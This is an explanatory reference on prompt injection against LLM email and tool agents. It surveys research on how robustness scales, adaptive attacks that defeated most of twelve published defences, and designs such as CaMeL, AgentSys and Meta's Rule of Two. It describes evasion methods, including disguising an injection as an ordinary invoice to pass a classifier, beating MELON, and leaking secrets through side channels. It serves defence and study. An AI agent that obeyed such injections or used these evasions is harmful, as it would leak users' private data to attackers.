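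Reasoning and training against attacks may reinforce each other. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested image-processing models on pictures altered to mislead them. Adding a warning to ignore any text in the picture made the model with no training against attacks slightly easier to fool, had little effect on a moderately trained one, and greatly helped the most thoroughly trained one. Similarly, longer reasoning did little to protect one 20-billion-parameter model until the researchers trained its image-processing component on attacks. They conclude that reasoning can enforce a rule only if the model still understands its input under attack. Nobody knows how well this carries over to emails, where the injection is usually perfectly readable.

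Researchers would need to train several sizes of model from the same generation on the same examples, then test them with new attacks, to find out whether capability makes security training more effective. Google's Gemini 2.5 results don't include the versions without security training that this comparison also needs.

### Does attack or defence gain more from computing power?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) came closest to that design, though it mostly tested classifiers instead of agents. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and performed tasks such as identifying spam. The attacker added a short string of tokens to make the model change a correct answer. The attack succeeds as soon as the classifier changes its answer, so these tests measure something like the first factor alone.

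Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. In film review classification, attacks succeeded almost every time on the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In spam detection, however, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to attack.

Adversarial training worked for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same resistance, which supports the claim that they learn more from security training, but each example took so much more computing power to process that they needed more overall. They were also better at resisting attacks placed slightly differently from those in training. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size.

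The researchers then compared the two sides' costs. Let D be the computing power spent on adversarial training and A the amount an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. Their results follow roughly

A = c × Dᵇ, with b less than 1

If b were 0.5, for example, the developer would have to spend four times as much on training to make the attacker spend twice as much. At every model size tested, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their spending.

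However, c was higher for larger models, so attacks on them initially took more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued, sufficiently large models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from models far smaller than today's leading ones. The comparison also leaves out how widely each side can reuse its work. A developer's training protects every user. The attacker in these tests had to attack each text separately, but DeepMind's software found single injections that worked across many conversations.

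### Attackers also get better models

These mechanisms all concern the model under attack, but attackers also use language models, and those are improving too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, but their attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. The study tested jailbreaks, so the exact relationship may differ for injections.

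If it does hold for injections, an agent is protected by being more capable than the attacker's model, and a general rise in capability wouldn't give it that advantage, because anyone can rent most of the best models. A company that runs its email assistant on a small, cheap model may even be at a disadvantage, since an attacker has to write an injection only once and can afford the most expensive model available.

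Attackers can also train against easier models before attempting a difficult one. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* trained first against GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna and finally Terra. The researchers presumably began with an easier model because a new attacker that failed every time against Terra would have had little to learn from.

A developer's test results can improve every year without its users becoming any safer. In a hypothetical example, a company releases one new model a year and tests each model in two ways.

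| Year | ASR of the attack from year 1 | ASR of the best attack available that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 45% |

An agent that nobody updates is worse off still, because its resistance stays the same while the attacks improve.

Researchers could measure whether attackers or target models are improving faster by keeping old models available and testing every generation of target against every generation of attacker, with the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. The results for a single target would show how much attackers had improved, and the results for a single attacker would show how much targets had improved. Comparing targets and attackers from the same year would show which side was ahead.

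## What can stop a leak when the model has been fooled?

Some defences try to stop a model from obeying an injection, for example by warning it, training it or filtering what it reads. Others limit what the agent can do once an injection has worked. Microsoft (2025) calls a defence probabilistic if it only makes a successful attack less likely, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injections, so Microsoft advises developers to assume that some will get through and to design systems that limit the harm they do.

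### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences in October 2025. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. They used both automated attacks that keep improving an injection, like Google DeepMind's, and a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

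Two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, and both failed at least 96% of the time. The table shows nine of the ten that target injections.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to obey only the user's part of the prompt | 100% |
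| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's request | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text with a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The researchers tested the defences in different ways, so the success rates can't be used to rank them. The contrast with static attacks is clearer. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and about 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Google DeepMind found a smaller contrast for the defences it added to Gemini.

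MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, the agent has to summarise what its tools returned instead of doing the user's task. If it makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction to make that call probably came from the tools' output. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that tells the agent not to make the call whenever it is summarising.

On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

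These attackers were unusually well equipped. For instance, their software had access to the classifiers' confidence scores for whether a text was malicious. Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which had six rounds to improve an injection and learned only how often each version worked. It still raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on an agent built on GPT-4o mini.

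One example shows why filters are easy to get around. A user asked the agent to pay a bill whose text the attacker controlled. The filter, PIGuard, removed a direct command to send money to the attacker. The attack software then rewrote the injection as an ordinary invoice with a small fee and new account details. No sentence in it read like a command, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker.

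Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. But combining several detectors did not solve the problem. None of the 12 defences restricts in advance what the agent can do, so these results don't apply to defences that set such restrictions.

### Removing one of the three conditions

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's three conditions for a leak into a rule for developers. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

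- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule also covers harmful changes such as deleting files, which fall under its last property.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives an injection in a spam message. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or have a person check any message to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it.

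The same approach works for other exit channels. The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the open web and knows the user's personal details. It is allowed to open only addresses that a trusted source has returned, not ones it has composed itself. A rule like this would have stopped the Rovo leak, in which the agent added private documents to the attacker's web address.

The rule limits some agents that people want. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so the rule requires a person to check its work. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as agents that run in the background with nobody there to approve their actions.

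An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. Meta suggests that it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any private data. An injection from the web might still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send the data out.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six designs for more limited agents.

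| Design | Restriction | What an injection might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent chooses its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the text of an email the agent was going to send anyway |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
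| Dual LLM | The model that has tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model writes |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a whole program before it reads untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

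Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Under "plan then execute", the agent commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An injection in a calendar event can't add a recipient or another call, but it can change the text of the email.

Designs that give the agent more freedom are more useful but less strict. An action selector can't summarise an inbox. A dual-LLM assistant can, but the attacker may tamper with the summary its reading model writes.

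### How CaMeL would handle the email attack

CaMeL is the best-known example of "code then execute". Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model writes a Python program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data but cannot change the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where every value came from.

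In the email example from the start of this reference, the user asked only for a summary of recent mail. CaMeL's planner would write a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them, and shows the result to the user. The attacker's message might fool the quarantined model, but the attack would go no further because the program has no step that sends email.

A request that involves sending data is harder to protect. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the latest sales figures to Priya, whose address is in a recent message.

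1. The planner sees this request but none of the mail. It writes a program that finds the message, extracts Priya's address, fetches the figures and sends them to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and gives the retrieved mail to the quarantined model, which has to find the address.
3. The mail includes an injection, and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address instead of Priya's. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
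4. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records its origin, an email that an outsider could have written. The planner never sees the address or the injection, so neither can persuade it to change the program.
5. Before the program sends the figures, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a short Python function that inspects a tool call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.
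6. If the policy requires recipients' addresses to come from the user or the user's own contacts, it denies the call. The figures stay where they are.

The interpreter would block the attacker's address without having to recognise the injection, even if the attacker had found a new way to fool the quarantined model. But it would also block Priya's real address if that came from the same kind of email. The user would then have to type the address, or the company would need a more permissive policy.

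### Leaks through permitted actions

Some tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number normally comes from the invoice. A policy has to accept that number for the agent to complete the task, but then it also lets a forged invoice through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that only two injections succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation. One was a payment of this kind, which CaMeL's developers consider outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check counted the quotation as a successful attack.

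Replies to email have a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to answer a message that happens to come from an attacker. The recipient is legitimate, since the user chose it, but an injection could still get the assistant to look up other sensitive information and hide it in the reply with invisible characters.

An attacker might also learn something without receiving a message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes several of these side channels. If a program contacts an outside website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. If a program stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition, an attacker who sees whether it stops learns whether the condition is true. An attacker who could choose the conditions would need at most 14 of these yes-or-no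 answers to work out a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is more than the 10,000 possible PINs.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that several permitted steps might combine to produce a data flow that nobody meant to allow. CaMeL also treats the user's request as fully trusted, so it offers little protection if the user pastes in an attacker's text. Any guarantee therefore covers only the flows that the policies forbid.

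### How many tasks does CaMeL still complete?

Published figures for CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo vary. Tallam and Miller give 67%, and *ConfGuard* (2026) gives 77%. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and compared it with the unprotected model.

| Agent built on GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
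|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when nobody was attacking the agent, it completed less than half as many tasks as it did without CaMeL. Part of the drop probably comes from the small model, because writing a correct program for data you haven't seen is harder than taking one step, looking at the result and choosing the next. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models and also found that CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

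CaMeL's policies provide much of its protection. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 with policy checks turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but utility fell sharply.

Someone also has to write those policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Using two models also adds delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that an agent could take more than ten seconds if the quarantined model had to process ten emails one at a time.

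Developers can have a language model write the rules instead, but then the protection depends partly on that model. DRIFT, for example, plans the agent's actions in advance and uses a model to judge any departure from the plan. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, which is still low.

### Tasks that change along the way

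A plan made in advance works only if the agent can predict what it will have to do. An online shop might email the customer a code and then ask for it, so the agent has to open the inbox even though the user never mentioned email. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require this kind of replanning, so a defence that forces the agent to keep to its original plan fails few of them for that reason.

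*AgentDyn* consists entirely of tasks that require replanning. Its 60 user tasks involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, with an average of about seven steps and three applications each. Combined with the attackers' goals, they make 560 test cases. Every task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail the tasks. These are the results for GPT-4o.

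| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

No defence in the table kept utility high and attacks rare. PIGuard removed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. The tool filter, which makes the agent choose its tools at the start, blocked tools the agent needed only later. CaMeL completed no tasks because its program could not adapt. DRIFT did best among the defences that restrict the agent's actions, though several researchers worked on both DRIFT and *AgentDyn*.

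Every task in the test requires replanning, so the 0% for CaMeL doesn't predict how many of a real user's requests would fail. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard injections, so their low success rates are weak evidence of security. *AgentDyn* found Meta-SecAlign the most practical defence, with 55.0% of tasks completed and 9.0% of attacks succeeding, but adaptive attacks defeated the same model 96% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

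Wen and colleagues designed AgentSys to keep reading separate from acting while still letting the agent change its plan. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies which fields it expects back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and returns only those fields, so the main agent never sees the full text. Before the worker can take an action of its own, such as sending a message, another model checks whether the action fits the user's request.

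On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, AgentSys completed 64.4% of tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time. Most of the protection came from isolation, since attacks succeeded only 2.2% of the time without the extra checks. An injection normally stays in an agent's context for the rest of the task and can influence every later decision. In undefended four-step tasks, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when the agent first read them in step one and 5.9% when it first read them in step three.

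However, AgentSys gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL. A field that should contain a name can contain an attacker's text, and the model that checks the worker's actions can make mistakes.

Another compromise is to check only the most sensitive details of a tool call. Ma and colleagues' defence, ROPE, blocks a call if a detail such as the recipient comes from untrusted content instead of the user. They report that in their own tests, it lowered utility by at most seven percentage points on AgentDojo and was the only effective defence on *AgentDyn* that didn't greatly reduce utility. They left CaMeL out of the *AgentDyn* comparison because it would have needed extensive new policies for each setting.

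Such rules also work best with separate, clearly defined tools, which may be why neither Progent nor CaMeL clearly helped in Nguyen and colleagues' command-line tests.

### What Google and Microsoft block

Large products combine both types of defence. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists several layers for Gemini, including in Workspace. Besides training the model, Google uses classifiers to remove malicious instructions from emails and files, and reminds the model to stick to the user's task. Other layers block particular routes by which data could leave, and Microsoft has similar ones.

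| Exit channel | Google's safeguard | Microsoft's safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically loaded image | Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses | Blocks leaks through images in a model's answer |
| Link that the user might click | Removes links that look suspicious to Google Safe Browsing | Blocks certain untrusted links |
| Explicit tool call | Asks the user to confirm some risky actions | Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to send it |

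The most complete of Google's safeguards is its rule against loading outside images. If Gemini never loads one, an injection can't use it to send data out, no matter how persuasive the injection was or what data it collected. Google says the EchoLeak attack therefore doesn't apply to Gemini. A list of approved sites is weaker because an approved site can pass the data on, as happened in EchoLeak.

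Removing suspicious links is less reliable, because Google has to recognise a link as unsafe. A link to an attacker's new, harmless-looking website might pass that check.

In April 2026 Google said that a central policy engine controls its deterministic defences in Workspace. These defences include rules about "tool chaining", which presumably restrict which tools an agent can use in sequence. Such a rule could stop an agent from reading private mail and then writing to a shared calendar, but Google doesn't list the combinations it blocks. Google can change these rules much faster than it can retrain a model, so it uses them for urgent repairs. Google tests each improvement by running simulated attacks with and without it, but has not published the success rates.

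Microsoft also lets companies keep data away from the model. An administrator can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. This protects those files whichever channel an attacker uses to get data out, but it also stops employees from asking Copilot about them.

Neither company claims to have closed every channel. Microsoft points out that an agent can leak a single bit of information just by using or not using a tool, if an attacker can see which it did.

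### Users who approve without reading

Asking for the user's approval may help with many of these problems, since the user knows what they wanted. But Meta, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and Tallam and Miller all warn that someone who sees dozens of requests a day may approve them automatically.

Even a careful user can miss an attack. Nobody will spot hidden characters by reading a draft, and checking a long email is harder through a voice assistant than on a computer screen. People who aren't programmers may not understand computer commands.

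Tallam and Miller suggest asking users for approval less often. Their agent would read low-risk information without permission, ask for a quick confirmation before making changes within the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments or outgoing email. That should make the remaining requests easier to take seriously, but an email assistant sends email often, so its users would still see many requests.

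### What a better model adds

Surrounding software adds a third factor to the earlier formula for a leak:

P(leak) = P(follows the injection) × P(completes the attack, given that it follows) × P(the software allows the leak)

Here the second factor is the chance that the model makes no disabling mistake, and the last is the chance that the software then lets the data out. The strong model without security training in the earlier example had a 0.57 chance of leaking data. If a user rejected four out of five malicious requests, that chance would fall to 0.57 × 0.2, or about 0.11. If a rule blocked every route out, the chance would be zero, however easy the model was to fool.

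In a design like CaMeL's, a more capable model should mainly raise the share of tasks completed, because it writes better programs and extracts information more accurately. The published completion rates of 67% and 77%, compared with 30% on GPT-4o mini, fit this, though differences between the tests may also have contributed. But even a more capable model can't complete a task that the design's restrictions rule out. CaMeL completed none of *AgentDyn*'s tasks on any of the study's models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

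A skilful planner can even weaken the protection if the software allows it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction required. This solved the user's problem well, but it also let an attacker control the agent through the file. With policy checks turned off, two attacks succeeded.
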